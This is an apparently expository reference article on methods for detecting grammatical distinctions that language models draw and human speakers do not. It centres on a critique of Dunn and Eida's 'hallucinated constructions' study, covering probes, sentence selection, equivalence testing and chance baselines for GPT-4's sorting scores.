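# How to find grammatical distinctions that language models draw and human speakers do not

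## What it means for a model to draw a distinction that speakers do not

Large language models learn grammar from very large amounts of text, without anyone programming in the rules. For several years, linguists have been checking how far a model's grammar agrees with that of human speakers, mostly by taking a pattern that speakers know and testing whether the model has learned it too. But a model might also treat two groups of sentences as grammatically different where speakers find only one kind. Such a division is a model-only distinction.

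In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for such distinctions in two ways. They had one model sort sentences under invented construction names, and they clustered another model's internal representations of sentences. They call what they found false positive, or hallucinated, constructions.

### Grammatical categories and constructions

A grammatical category is a property that the grammar of a language encodes, such as number. English nouns are singular or plural ("car", "cars"), and verbs have to agree with them. Some languages also have a dual, for exactly two things. English speakers can tell two cars from three, but English grammar uses the plural for both. A distinction can therefore be real and easy to notice without being grammatical, so when a model separates two groups of sentences, the difference between them may not be a grammatical one.

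A construction is a learned pairing of a grammatical form with a meaning. Goldberg (2003), in *Constructions*, compares "Liza bought a book for Zach" with "Liza bought Zach a book". The first can mean that Liza bought the book for a third person because Zach was too busy to buy it himself. The second can only mean that Liza intended to give Zach the book. No word in the second sentence means "give", so Goldberg assigns that part of the meaning to the form itself. This form, a subject and a verb followed by two objects, is called the double object construction. On this account, a pattern counts as a construction if something about its form or function does not follow from its parts or from other constructions. Many linguists of the same school also count fully predictable patterns if they are frequent enough.

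### Language models, embeddings, probes and minimal pairs

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to a word like "wasn't". To write text, the model picks a word, adds it to the end and predicts again.

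A language model represents a word or a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. For example, "hard" and "difficult" both occur before "decision" and both describe climbing steep hills, so their embeddings lie close together. A researcher can average the embeddings of all the words in a sentence to get one embedding for the whole sentence, and then measure which sentences lie near each other.

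People can't read an embedding by eye, so they use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's embeddings. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to identify a text's language from the activity of a network's first hidden layer. If the probe's errors fall far enough during training, that layer must contain information about the language. But a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing, since a different probe might have found it.

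A minimal pair is two sentences or phrases that differ only in the property under test, such as "a beautiful five days" and "a five beautiful days". Both phrases use the same words, but only the first order is good English. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, scored such contrasts by the probabilities a model assigns. In their training text, adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals did, so a model could prefer the first phrase without knowing anything about the construction, which is a usual difficulty with minimal pairs. To measure that effect, they removed text until adjectives and numerals were equally likely after the article.

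### How a standard construction test works

Dunn and Eida illustrate the usual procedure with two phrases:

- five terrible weeks
- a terrible five weeks

The second is odd because the adjective comes before the numeral and the singular article "a" comes before a plural noun. English speakers accept it anyway, and linguists have written about a dozen papers on what it allows.

In this test, a linguist first decides by introspection that a construction exists, using their own judgement of what is grammatical or what counts as the same construction. The linguist then collects examples from a corpus or makes them up, and checks whether a model separates them from similar phrases that lack the construction.

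*A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (Mahowald, 2023) collected GPT-3's ratings of phrases like "a beautiful five days". Each prompt contained eight sentences labelled "good" or "bad", followed by a new sentence, and the rating came from the probability GPT-3 gave to "good" or "bad" as the next word. The study compared the construction with the ordinary "five beautiful days" and with four broken versions: one with the adjective and numeral swapped, one without the adjective, one with a singular noun and one without the article. After exclusions, 126 people rated the same kinds of sentence. Both the people and GPT-3 rated the unusual construction about as highly as the ordinary phrase and all four broken versions significantly lower, which by the standards of this research means that GPT-3 had learned the construction.

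Later work has changed the models and the measurements more than the design. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) used a probe instead of a prompt to test BERT, an older language model from Google, on phrases like "face to face" and "day to day". *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests meaning instead of form, with about 43,000 items for nine constructions. One item starts from "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", and the model should then assign a higher probability to Emma being the harder one to help. The majority vote of native speakers was correct on 96.65% of a sample of 896 items. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some.

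According to *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), models across this literature recognise the form of constructions but do less well on their meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) is more favourable and covers a much wider range of models than past work on constructional meaning. The two papers disagree about how well models handle a list of constructions that still comes from linguists. Oba and Sugawara, for example, took their nine constructions from earlier publications.

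### Why the test cannot find a model's false positives

Comparing a model with speakers on any possible construction gives four outcomes.

| | The model separates the sentences | The model does not separate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Speakers have the construction** | True positive: the model has learned it | False negative: the model has missed it |
| **Speakers do not have it** | False positive: a model-only distinction | True negative: neither has it |

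The result of a standard test always falls in the top row, because a linguist has already decided that speakers have the construction. Either the model's output matches the linguist's judgment or the researcher marks it wrong, and more data or a better model would not change this. To reach the lower left cell with a minimal pair, researchers would have to write two sentences that differ only in a property that the model is sensitive to and speakers are not, which is impossible if the category has not occurred to them.

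One result in the work already described comes close to showing a distinction that a model draws and speakers do not. Linguists had claimed that "a beautiful mere five days" is better than "a mere beautiful five days". When Mahowald tested both orders, GPT-3 significantly preferred the supposedly worse one, while 99 human raters showed no clear preference. But this difference was found only because linguists had already proposed the contrast and human ratings were available to contradict them. It is also weak evidence about speakers, since a preference can exist without reaching significance. The sentences scored rather low overall, and Mahowald leaves open the possibility that better examples would reveal a preference.

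Dunn and Eida point out that a construction found only in a model might be an error, a construction that speakers have but linguists have overlooked, or one from a dialect or register that linguists have yet to describe. In the last two cases, the entry belongs in the top row instead of the lower left cell, so placing it correctly depends on how well linguists know the way speakers use the language.

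### What the missing cell does to the score

Dunn and Eida illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Suppose an English speaker knows 10,000 constructions and a model knows 9,000 of them. A standard test would give the same result whether or not the model also had 20,000 constructions that the speaker lacks, because the test samples only from the speaker's 10,000.

Two ordinary measures separate the cases. Recall is the share of the speaker's constructions that the model has, and precision is the share of the model's constructions that the speaker has:

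- recall = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%
- precision = 9,000 / (9,000 + 20,000) ≈ 31%

Precision would be 100% without the extra 20,000. They lower the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from about 0.95 to about 0.46.

Dunn and Eida speak loosely when they describe the second case as one where the false positive rate exceeds the true positive rate. Strictly, a false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of all things that are not constructions. No such number exists, because any way of dividing up sentences that speakers do not recognise would count as a non-construction. There are 2<sup>99</sup> − 1 ways, about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, to divide just 100 sentences into two groups. Against a total like that, a model with 20,000 spurious categories would have a false positive rate of practically zero. Precision is the better measure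 here because it needs only a list of the model's categories.

Nobody has that list either, and the figure of 10,000 for speakers is an idealisation. In a later paper, *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, Goldberg describes a construction as "an emergent cluster of lossy (imperfect) memory traces". These clusters have no sharp boundaries and change with experience, so two people could count the same speaker's constructions and get different totals without either being wrong. The example shows what a recall-only test would miss, but it doesn't estimate how many model-only distinctions there are.

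### Two errors that share a name

In the table above, a false positive is a category that the model has and speakers lack. In experimental work, the term can also refer to a researcher's error of reporting that a model makes a distinction when it does not. "False discovery" is a better name for the researcher's error because the two meanings are easy to confuse.

A probe can find a distinction in a network that has never learned it. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the usual analysis reported spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained version of BERT, a language model, with random weights. When the network is fed 300 texts from the film site IMDb, a simple probe on its internal activity predicts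 with some success whether a text is positive or negative. Presumably the activity still carries some information about the words in the text, and the probe uses that. It would be wrong to conclude that the network has a category for favourable reviews, because it has learned nothing about films or opinions.

A report of a model-only distinction is true only if the model has made a false positive, by drawing a distinction that speakers do not, and the researcher has not made one, by attributing to the model a distinction it does not draw. The report can be wrong because the method produced the split, or because speakers turn out to make the same split. Evidence against one of these failures is not evidence against the other. A very accurate classifier, for instance, does not show whether speakers make the split.

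### Decoded, represented, used

Even when a model has a split, "the model distinguishes these sentences" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. The "a terrible five weeks" construction is again an example.

1. **A probe can decode the split.** From the embeddings, a classifier can tell new examples of "a terrible five weeks" from new examples of "five terrible weeks". It might do so simply by detecting the word "a".
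2. **The model represents the split as a category.** Its internal states group "a terrible five weeks" with "a mere fifty cents" and "a delicious four courses", across different nouns and adjectives, and what the group has in common is the construction and not some by-product such as the article or the length of the phrase.
3. **The model uses the split.** Its predictions depend on it. "A mere fifty cents" takes a singular verb and "a delicious four courses" a plural one, so verb agreement is one place where the category could do some work. If it does, altering the part of the internal state that carries the category should change which verb the model predicts.

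The step from the first claim to the second can easily fail. A probe may have learned to detect a feature that merely accompanied the interesting one in its training examples, and a researcher can seldom tell which of the two it detects. For constructions, the researcher must also show that the distinction carries a meaning, because a construction includes one. Dunn and Eida note that a model may separate two similar forms without being able to interpret the difference. A split with no meaning could still be a grammatical category, but it would not be a construction in Goldberg's sense.

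*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between the second claim and the third with a case from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. The same gap exists in language models, which can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

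Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, similarly sort ideas of representation into information, usable information and information in use. A rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls, in a perfectly readable format, without the rat using it to look for cheese. The paper's levels do not line up exactly with the three claims above. It puts decoding by a simple linear classifier at the middle level, on the grounds that information so easy to extract is in a format the rest of the system could use. That is a fair point about format, but wall texture passes the same test, and so would sentence length. Linear decoding alone therefore supports only the first claim. Dunn and Eida's title uses the verb "learn", which implies at least the second.

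## Choosing the sentences and the human judgements to compare against

A search for distinctions that only the model draws starts with sentences that speakers treat as one category, so that any division the model makes among them is a candidate. Such a set is hard to put together because sentences that look uniform may differ in ways linguists already know about, and one linguist's opinion is not enough to show that speakers treat them as a single category.

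### The 500 sentences

Dunn and Eida took their sentences from the English corpora of Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages in which annotators have marked the grammatical relations between words. They searched the annotations for clauses of the same form and collected 100 sentences for each of five types:

- intransitive clauses, which have no object
- transitive clauses with a noun phrase as the object
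- transitive clauses with another clause as the object
- passive clauses
- double object clauses

They then used introspection to check that each set contained only one clause-level construction. (Both models they tested went on to divide the sets anyway.) Below the level of the clause, the sentences vary a good deal, as some of the examples in the paper show:

| Set | One sentence | Another from the same set | What differs |
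|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | "One little boy stands up" | "I literally just pretty much woke up and left this morning" | One verb or two |
| Transitive with clause | "Quinn realized that he should be going" | "The Great Powers realized they had to change their decision" | With or without "that" |
| Passive | "boarding will be denied by the airline" | "Sufaat was arrested in December 2001" | With or without a by-phrase |
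| Double object | "I faxed you the promotional" | "I give his case some thought" | Whether anyone receives anything |

Linguists recognise all of these differences. Many would treat "give some thought" as a light-verb expression, in which "give" has lost most of its usual meaning. Many also divide intransitive verbs into those whose subject does something ("laugh") and those whose subject undergoes something ("fall"). If a model split the intransitive set this way, the split would only reproduce a distinction already in the textbooks.

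Linguists may count sentences that differ only in something like the presence of "that" as one construction or two, depending on how finely they want to divide. In *Particle placement and the case for "allostructions"*, Cappelle (2022) treats "pick up the book" and "pick the book up" as two variants, or "allostructions", of a more general construction that leaves the word order open. He sees little reason to derive one order from the other and doubts that they differ in meaning. The same analysis could apply to clauses with and without "that", so Dunn and Eida can reasonably call each set a single construction. But speakers who treat two forms as variants still know both, so a model that separated the sentences by the word "that" would not have found a distinction that speakers lack.

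The printed examples give no sign that the clusters differ in how often their sentences contain a by-phrase or "that". For the passives, Dunn and Eida print three sentences from each of GPT-4's two clusters, and in both clusters one sentence has a by-phrase and two do not. For the clausal objects, which they clustered with a smaller model, each group of three has two sentences with "that" and one without. But they matched these examples by verb, setting one "driven by" against another "driven by" and "believe" against "believe". Matching by verb tends to match the by-phrase and "that" as well, so the printed examples could look balanced even if by-phrases were much more common in one cluster. Counting the by-phrases in all 100 passives would show whether they are.

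### What to match and what to record

A model could also split the sentences by length, main verb, topic or register (the kind of language suited to a particular setting). For example, one transitive sentence in the set, "You can change the color of a control", seems to come from a software manual, and another is about someone buying a gatehouse in 1613.

Dunn and Eida did not control for length, partly because they were looking for unknown constructions and could not choose what went into each cluster. They say in a footnote that factors such as length could not explain the clusters alone, but length could still contribute. In their printed transitive examples, the three sentences from one cluster have 8, 12 and 8 words, while the three from the other have 12 each. Six sentences are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but the difference is worth checking in the full set.

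Recording these properties is easier than matching sentences on them. If a researcher records each sentence's length, verb, source text, tense and type of subject before running the model, anyone can later check whether a split corresponds to one of them. The record should also include the structure inside the clause, including by-phrases, "that", pronouns and coordinated verbs.

Matching requires control over the sentences. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, generated theirs from templates. For each of 1,000 sets, they drew four verbs at random from ten that fit all four of their constructions, then filled in suitable names and objects. Each verb occurred once in each construction, so the construction could not be identified from the verb. But templates vary only in planned ways, so they are poorly suited to finding a distinction nobody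 has thought of. Corpus sentences are probably better for that search, and templates can then be used to test a particular candidate distinction.

### How reliable a linguist's judgement is

The human standard can come from a linguist, an annotation scheme or a sample of speakers. Different people can apply an annotation scheme and get the same answer, but it labels only the differences its designers considered, so it can't show that speakers draw no others. Dunn and Eida used an annotation scheme to collect sentences and relied on introspection for the rest.

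Linguists' introspection has done quite well in large tests. For *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) randomly sampled sentences that linguists had marked as bad or doubtful in ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and paired each with a better one. They tested 149 pairs on 936 people without training in linguistics. These people agreed with the linguists on 85% to 99% of the pairs, depending on the task and the statistics. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the estimate of 95%, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, from a task in which people chose the better of two sentences. Eight pairs did not show the expected result in that task, and two of those showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in all three tasks.

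In *SNAP judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) repeated the exercise with 100 new pairs from the same journal. Of these, 89 showed a significant effect in the linguists' direction in both a rating task and a choice task. Participants chose the sentence linguists preferred more than 90% of the time in 52 pairs, but no more than 75% of the time in 19. There was no gap in effect size between the clear cases and the doubtful ones, even though the articles often present these contrasts as grammatical versus ungrammatical.

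These figures don't carry over to Dunn and Eida's judgements. They come from two studies that tested whether people find one sentence worse than another. The 500 sentences are all ordinary English, and the question is whether two of them belong to the same construction. Sprouse and colleagues left out judgements about meaning, such as whether a sentence is ambiguous, and warned that agreement might be different for those. They also pointed out that agreement does not prove either side correct.

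Dunn and Eida also knew which cluster each sentence came from when they made their final judgements, and they give no figure for agreement between judges. They could easily have shuffled the sentences and asked linguists who had not seen the clusters to look for a grammatical division.

A deeper difficulty is that linguists may be unable to show that a construction does not exist. Cappelle (2024), in *Can Construction Grammar Be Proven Wrong?*, asks whether they could do so, even in principle, for every construction they propose. His test case is again the English verb-particle construction in its most general form, which he finds experiments cannot verify, although he thinks linguistic reasoning can still support it. Dunn and Eida raise this problem against earlier probing studies, but their own conclusion has it too. They argue that introspection cannot be the unquestioned standard for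 which constructions exist, and then use it to decide that the model's constructions do not exist. A researcher can avoid this problem only by deciding in advance what speakers would do differently if they had the distinction, and then checking whether they do it.

### What people do when they sort sentences

In *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, Bencini and Goldberg (1999) asked people to sort 16 sentences into four piles of four by overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions, so people could group "Anita threw the hammer" with the other "throw" sentences or with the other plain transitives. Of the participants, 41% sorted entirely by construction and none sorted entirely by verb. The fuller report, *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning* (2000), notes that people usually prefer to sort by a single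 simple property, which should have favoured the verb.

Gries and Wulff (2005), in *Do foreign language learners also have constructions?*, repeated the sorting experiment with German students of English. For each student, they counted how many sentences would have to change piles to make a perfect sort, with 12 as the maximum. On average, the students' piles were 3.45 moves from a perfect sort by construction and 8.85 moves from a perfect sort by verb.

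Such results depend on the details of the task. Li and colleagues report that the original experimenters got significantly different results when they ran the study twice and changed only the wording of the instructions. Gries and Wulff gave no example of how to sort, because the original experimenters suspected that their own example had influenced people. The preference for sorting by construction is less clear in other languages. According to Li and colleagues, 40 people sorted German sentences mainly by verb, and 16 people sorting Spanish sentences were about evenly divided. The German researcher suspected that an earlier experiment had affected the participants.

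A sort shows which difference people find most important under particular instructions. Someone who sorts by construction still knows that "throw" and "slice" are different verbs. Likewise, people who ignored the model's division when sorting the 100 passives might still be able to see it. Better evidence would come from a direct question. A researcher could show a speaker one passive from the first cluster and then two more, one from each cluster, and ask which of the two is the same kind of sentence as the first. Speakers who cannot see the division should pick the one from the first cluster about 50% of the time.

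### Showing that speakers lack a distinction

Suppose 20 speakers make one choice each and 11 of them match the model's clusters. This rate of 55% is not significantly different from chance, but it doesn't show that speakers lack the distinction. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%, so the true rate could be 70%, and speakers who matched the clusters that often would clearly know something about the division.

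An equivalence test deals with this by putting the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, for example a matching rate above 55% or below 45%. The test then has to reject both possibilities: that the true rate is 55% or more, and that it is 45% or less. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. For *n* independent choices with an observed rate *p*, the interval is approximately

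*p* ± 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Now suppose 100 speakers make 16 choices each and match the clusters in 816 of the 1,600 cases, or 51%. The interval is about 49% to 53%, so the researcher can say that any effect is smaller than the chosen limit.

The study needs enough choices to have a fair chance of passing the test. If speakers are really at 50%, about 860 independent choices give an 80% chance of passing with these limits. Widening the limits to 40% and 60% reduces that to about 215. But one person's choices are not fully independent. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the 1,600 choices are equivalent to only about 910 independent ones, which is still enough. Answers about the same sentence are also correlated, so the study needs many different sentences too.

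The limits matter because a large enough sample will probably show a significant difference between any two minimally different types of sentence, as Mahowald and colleagues point out. Their choice experiment, which had 201 participants after exclusions, had an 80% chance of detecting a contrast on which 70% of people preferred one sentence. A null result in a study like that would do little to rule out a 55% preference. For obvious contrasts, they also recommend the shortcut of asking five people and accepting a unanimous answer. A divided answer from five people, however, is no evidence that speakers lack a distinction, and the shortcut relies on what is known about published contrasts, where a linguist already expected everyone to agree.

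The same speakers should also do the task with a distinction they certainly have, such as passive against double object clauses. If they perform at chance on this distinction too, they have misunderstood the task. Speakers could also score high on the model's split without noticing any grammar. For example, if one cluster contained more sentences about weather, they could match sentences by topic. At least some items should therefore be balanced for topic and length across the clusters.

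### Dialects and individual speakers

Some speakers may have the distinction even if the average is close to chance. If 5% of speakers always matched the clusters and everyone else guessed, the overall rate would be 52.5%, well within the limits above. Those 5% might be careful readers, or they might share a dialect in which the distinction is part of the grammar.

In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. Many speakers of other dialects don't know this rule and may hear both as careless versions of "she is working". If researchers used those speakers' judgements as the human standard, they would record a false positive for a model that had correctly learned the distinction.

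Dunn and Eida, who allow for undescribed dialects, also ask whose grammar should be the standard. In usage-based theories of grammar, repeated use makes some constructions more entrenched (firmly established) than others, and this varies between individuals and communities. A language model learns from the writing of many communities at once. Dunn and Eida ask whether GPT-4 should know the constructions of written American English, spoken Nigerian English or Indian English. Their experiments can't distinguish a dialect construction from an error, since the only human standard is the introspection of linguists. The title of their paper makes the much broader claim that humans do not know these constructions.

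Researchers testing speakers would need to specify the population before the test and report each person's results as well as the average. Ideally, they would include speakers of several dialects. Even then, a finding that speakers lack the distinction would apply only to the people tested and to this kind of text.

### Choosing sentences on which models disagree

A set of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, and speakers can judge only a fraction of them. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, which compared nine language models, from simple tables of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2. They showed people two eight-word sentences and asked which one they were more likely to come across. With randomly chosen pairs, the models mostly preferred the same sentence, and the human answers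 revealed no significant difference between the models.

So they looked for controversial pairs, where one model rates the first sentence as more likely and another model rates the second as more likely. GPT-2, for instance, rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more likely than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, rated the sentence about rust as more likely, and so did all ten people who saw the pair.

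Golan and colleagues found some of these pairs in existing text and generated others by computer. To generate a pair, they started with a natural sentence and replaced one word at a time, lowering the sentence's probability under one model while keeping its probability under the other at least as high as the original sentence's. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was much less likely than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. They then swapped the models' roles and made a second sentence from the same original.

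The participants were 100 native English speakers in the United States, split into ten groups of ten that each saw different sentences. Each person judged 144 pairs targeting particular models, nine random pairs and twelve controls in which one sentence was a scrambled version of the other. Golan and colleagues replaced 21 people who got more than one control wrong. The models differed clearly on the controversial pairs. GPT-2 predicted the human choices best overall, while the weakest models did worse than chance on the computer-made pairs. But even the strongest models rated some altered versions of natural sentences at least as likely as the originals, which people preferred.

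The same approach could help with candidate splits. If two models each divide the passives into two groups, but in different places, a researcher could look for a sentence that one model groups with sentence A and the other groups with sentence B, then ask speakers whether it belongs with A or B. If speakers consistently agree with one model, they can probably see the split it makes. If an equivalence test shows that they choose each sentence about 50% of the time, they favour neither model, and both splits remain candidates.

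This would need a different question, since Golan and colleagues asked how likely a sentence was, not what kind it was. Their reasoning would also change slightly, because when two models disagree about which sentence is more likely, at least one must be wrong, but two models could group passives differently, one by tense and the other by whether they have a by-phrase, and both be right. It would also take more people per item, since at least nine out of ten participants agreed on only 36.6% of the controversial pairs from existing text, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs.

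Controversial sentences are unusual by design, so the results can't show how common model-only distinctions are. The method also wouldn't select sentences that reveal a distinction both models draw in the same way. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that finding failures common to all models would require other procedures. Models trained on much the same text may well share such failures.

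## Asking a model to sort sentences under invented construction names

The most direct way to find out whether a model divides a set of sentences is to ask it to sort them. In their first experiment, Dunn and Eida asked GPT-4 to sort sentences from each of their five sets under invented names for constructions.

### The task and the scores

A prompt might name an invented "Reverted Focus construction", give one passive sentence as an example and list six more passives. GPT-4 then had to output only the three that were instances of the construction. The procedure comes from earlier work by Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi, who used a real construction that appeared in three of the six sentences. In the new version, linguists would say all six sentences match the example equally well, so no choice of three is correct.

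The other names were Pristine Exemplar, Alternate Application, Normalized Attribution and Entrenched Objective. Dunn and Eida avoided real names because GPT-4 might have read about those constructions, and because a construction that linguists have overlooked has no name. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of name and clause type, or 2,500 in all. They drew the example and the six sentences at random for each prompt.

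They then scored how consistently GPT-4 grouped each pair of sentences. Two sentences count as grouped together if GPT-4 picks both or leaves out both. If a pair comes up in three prompts and GPT-4 groups the two sentences together in two of them, the pair scores 66%. A pair that always gets the same treatment scores 100%.

| Clause type | Consistency, lowest to highest of the five names | Cluster score |
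|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 92.7% to 94.5% | 74.8% |
| Transitive with noun phrase | 92.0% to 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Transitive with clause | 90.3% to 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Passive | 93.2% to 94.4% | 80.5% |
| Double object | 91.3% to 93.8% | 74.2% |

The 25 consistency scores average 93.0%. Dunn and Eida conclude that neither the name nor the example influences the sorting. They argue that if GPT-4 had relied on either, its groupings would have changed from prompt to prompt, so stable groupings must come from a distinction that the model makes itself. A linguist who had proposed a Reverted Focus construction would have seen it confirmed with more than 90% accuracy. So either introspection is unreliable or GPT-4 has hallucinated a construction, and after comparing sentences from the two clusters, Dunn and Eida decide that it is a hallucination.

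But they don't report the score a model would get by picking three sentences at random, and that score is very high.

### What random sorting would score

This calculation is original to this reference. It assumes that every prompt contains six sentences drawn at random from the 100, that the model always picks three, and that pairs are scored as in the 66% example.

The six sentences in each prompt make 15 pairs, so 100 prompts produce 1,500 appearances of pairs. But 100 sentences make 4,950 possible pairs, so the average pair appears only 0.3 times. Most never appear, and of the pairs that do appear, about 86% appear only once. The model can't sort a pair inconsistently if it sees the pair only once, so these pairs score 100% however the model sorted them. Only about one pair per combination should appear exactly four times, like the one Dunn and Eida use to illustrate perfect agreement.

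Now suppose the model picks at random. Any sentence has two of the other five on its own side, so a given pair ends up together with probability 2/5 and apart with probability 3/5. A pair seen twice gets the same treatment both times with probability

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

and then scores 100%. Otherwise it scores 50%. The average is 0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 50% = 76%, and a pair seen three times also averages 76%. Combining these with the pairs seen once gives

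0.86 × 100% + 0.14 × 76% ≈ 96.6%

So a model with no preferences would score about 96.6% if every pair counts equally, about 76% if pairs seen once are left out, and about 93.8% if each pair is weighted by the number of times it was seen. Dunn and Eida don't specify in the paper which of these methods they used.

Suppose a model divides the 100 sentences into two fixed groups of 50 and always tries to pick sentences from the same group as the example. Six random sentences include exactly three from each group only 32% of the time. Otherwise, because it must pick three, the model has to leave out some matches or include sentences from the other group. If it chooses at random among equally good candidates, it scores only 81% on repeated pairs, even though it is perfectly consistent in applying a distinction that only the model draws. A model that ignores grammar and always picks the three shortest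 sentences scores slightly higher.

| How the model picks three sentences | Repeated pairs only | Every pair counts equally | Every sighting counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 76% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| By a fixed division into two groups of 50 | 81% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| Always the three shortest | 83% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

The published average of 93.0% is closest to the result for random sorting with every sighting counted equally. It's a little lower, so the calculation probably doesn't reproduce the scoring exactly. If Dunn and Eida scored only repeated pairs, 93% would be far above chance, but also far above what either consistent strategy achieves. It seems more likely that they included pairs seen once, in which case the consistency scores are no evidence that GPT-4 sorted consistently. They are not good evidence that it sorted at random either, since a perfectly consistent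 model would have scored only a point or so higher.

The similar scores for the five names are also weaker evidence than they look, because each score measures consistency only among prompts that use the same name. GPT-4 could have grouped the passives one way under "Reverted Focus" and a completely different way under "Pristine Exemplar", and still scored 93% with both. Showing that the name makes no difference would require comparing the groupings themselves between names.

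### The clusters

Dunn and Eida then looked for larger groups. They recorded how often GPT-4 returned each pair of sentences in the same answer and divided the sentences into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre. They report that between 71.1% and 80.5% of sentences were paired only with others from their own cluster, and consider this stronger evidence for hallucinated constructions than the consistency scores.

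The scores are probably the share of pairings that stay within a cluster, possibly averaged over sentences. They can't simply be the share of sentences. Each set has 100 sentences, so that share would be a whole-number percentage, and four of the five scores are not whole numbers.

On that reading, the chance level depends on the cluster sizes, which Dunn and Eida don't give. With two clusters of 50, about half of all random pairings stay within a cluster. The share rises to 74% with clusters of 85 and 15, and to 82% with clusters of 90 and 10, because most sentences are in the big cluster. Random sorting would do somewhat better than these figures, since k-means chooses the clusters to fit the pairings.

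But the cluster scores are also compatible with a real division. The perfectly consistent model with two groups of 50 would keep only about 78% of its pairings within a group, because the request for three sentences would often force it to mix the groups. Scores of 71% to 80% would therefore be fairly good evidence that GPT-4 sorted consistently if its clusters were nearly equal in size, but very weak evidence if one cluster held most of the sentences. Knowing the sizes of ten clusters would help a lot in judging how much this part of the experiment shows.

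### Length, topic and position

A sort that clearly beats chance might still have nothing to do with grammar. If the clusters were the shorter and longer halves of the set, the model that always picks the three shortest sentences would also keep about 78% of its pairings within a cluster. Nobody could tell it apart from a model with a grammatical category by looking only at the scores.

The three verb-matched pairs of passives that Dunn and Eida print give a small hint of this. The sentence in the second cluster is longer each time: 15 words against 10 for "driven", 19 against 17 for "used", and 16 against 11 for "arrested". With only three pairs, one cluster or the other would have all the longer sentences by chance one time in four, so this is only a reason to count the words in all 100. Topic could have a similar effect.

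A name's position in the list can also affect the model's choice. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines position bias in multiple-choice questions as a preference for some orderings of the options regardless of their content, and tests for it by moving the correct answer through every position. With five options per question, *SCOPE* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models as many as 160 options and found a preference for early ones. The preference remained when the list was numbered backwards, so the models were apparently responding to the order rather than to low numbers.

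The effect of position can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) had models choose between two texts and showed each pair in both orders. In the median run, position decided 40% of the choices, meaning that the model preferred a different text when the order changed. This share ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 runs. It also depended on the material. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of choices by position when one of the texts was a product description it had written itself, compared with 26% of its other choices.

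The effect of this on the sorting experiment depends on how the six sentences were ordered. If the order was random, a model that always picked the first three would be sorting at random, and position could only hide a real distinction. But a program might draw six sentences and leave them in the order of the source file. Picking the first three would then sort sentences by their place in the file, just as picking the three shortest sorts them by length, and would produce the same high consistency. Neighbouring sentences in a corpus often come from the same text, so the resulting clusters might even seem to have a topic.

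Changing the example could help separate a category from a simple rule of this kind. If GPT-4 divides the passives into groups A and B, it should pick A sentences when the example is from A and B sentences when the example is from B. A model that always picks the shortest sentences will pick the same ones whatever the example is. Dunn and Eida argue that the example should have no influence at all. That is true of how the sentences are grouped, but which group the model picks should depend on the example.

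### A prompt that presupposes three matches

The prompt presupposes that the named construction exists and that exactly three sentences contain it. As far as linguists know, both assumptions are false. A person might object that there is no such construction, or that all six sentences are the same. In 2,500 prompts, GPT-4 answered only a few times that none of the sentences matched, and once it returned a single sentence.

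In one of these refusals, GPT-4's explanation was that none of the sentences had a possessive pronoun such as "theirs" as the subject of a subordinate clause after a verb such as "knew". Dunn and Eida call this explanation partly nonsensical and far too specific for a construction. They take it as a clue that the hallucinated constructions are overly specific descriptions. They connect this with evidence that large models can retain rare patterns in very long contexts, whereas people learn constructions partly by forgetting details. But the explanation describes the example sentence. If it reflects how GPT-4 arrived at its answer, the example strongly influenced that answer, which doesn't fit well with the claim that examples have no influence.

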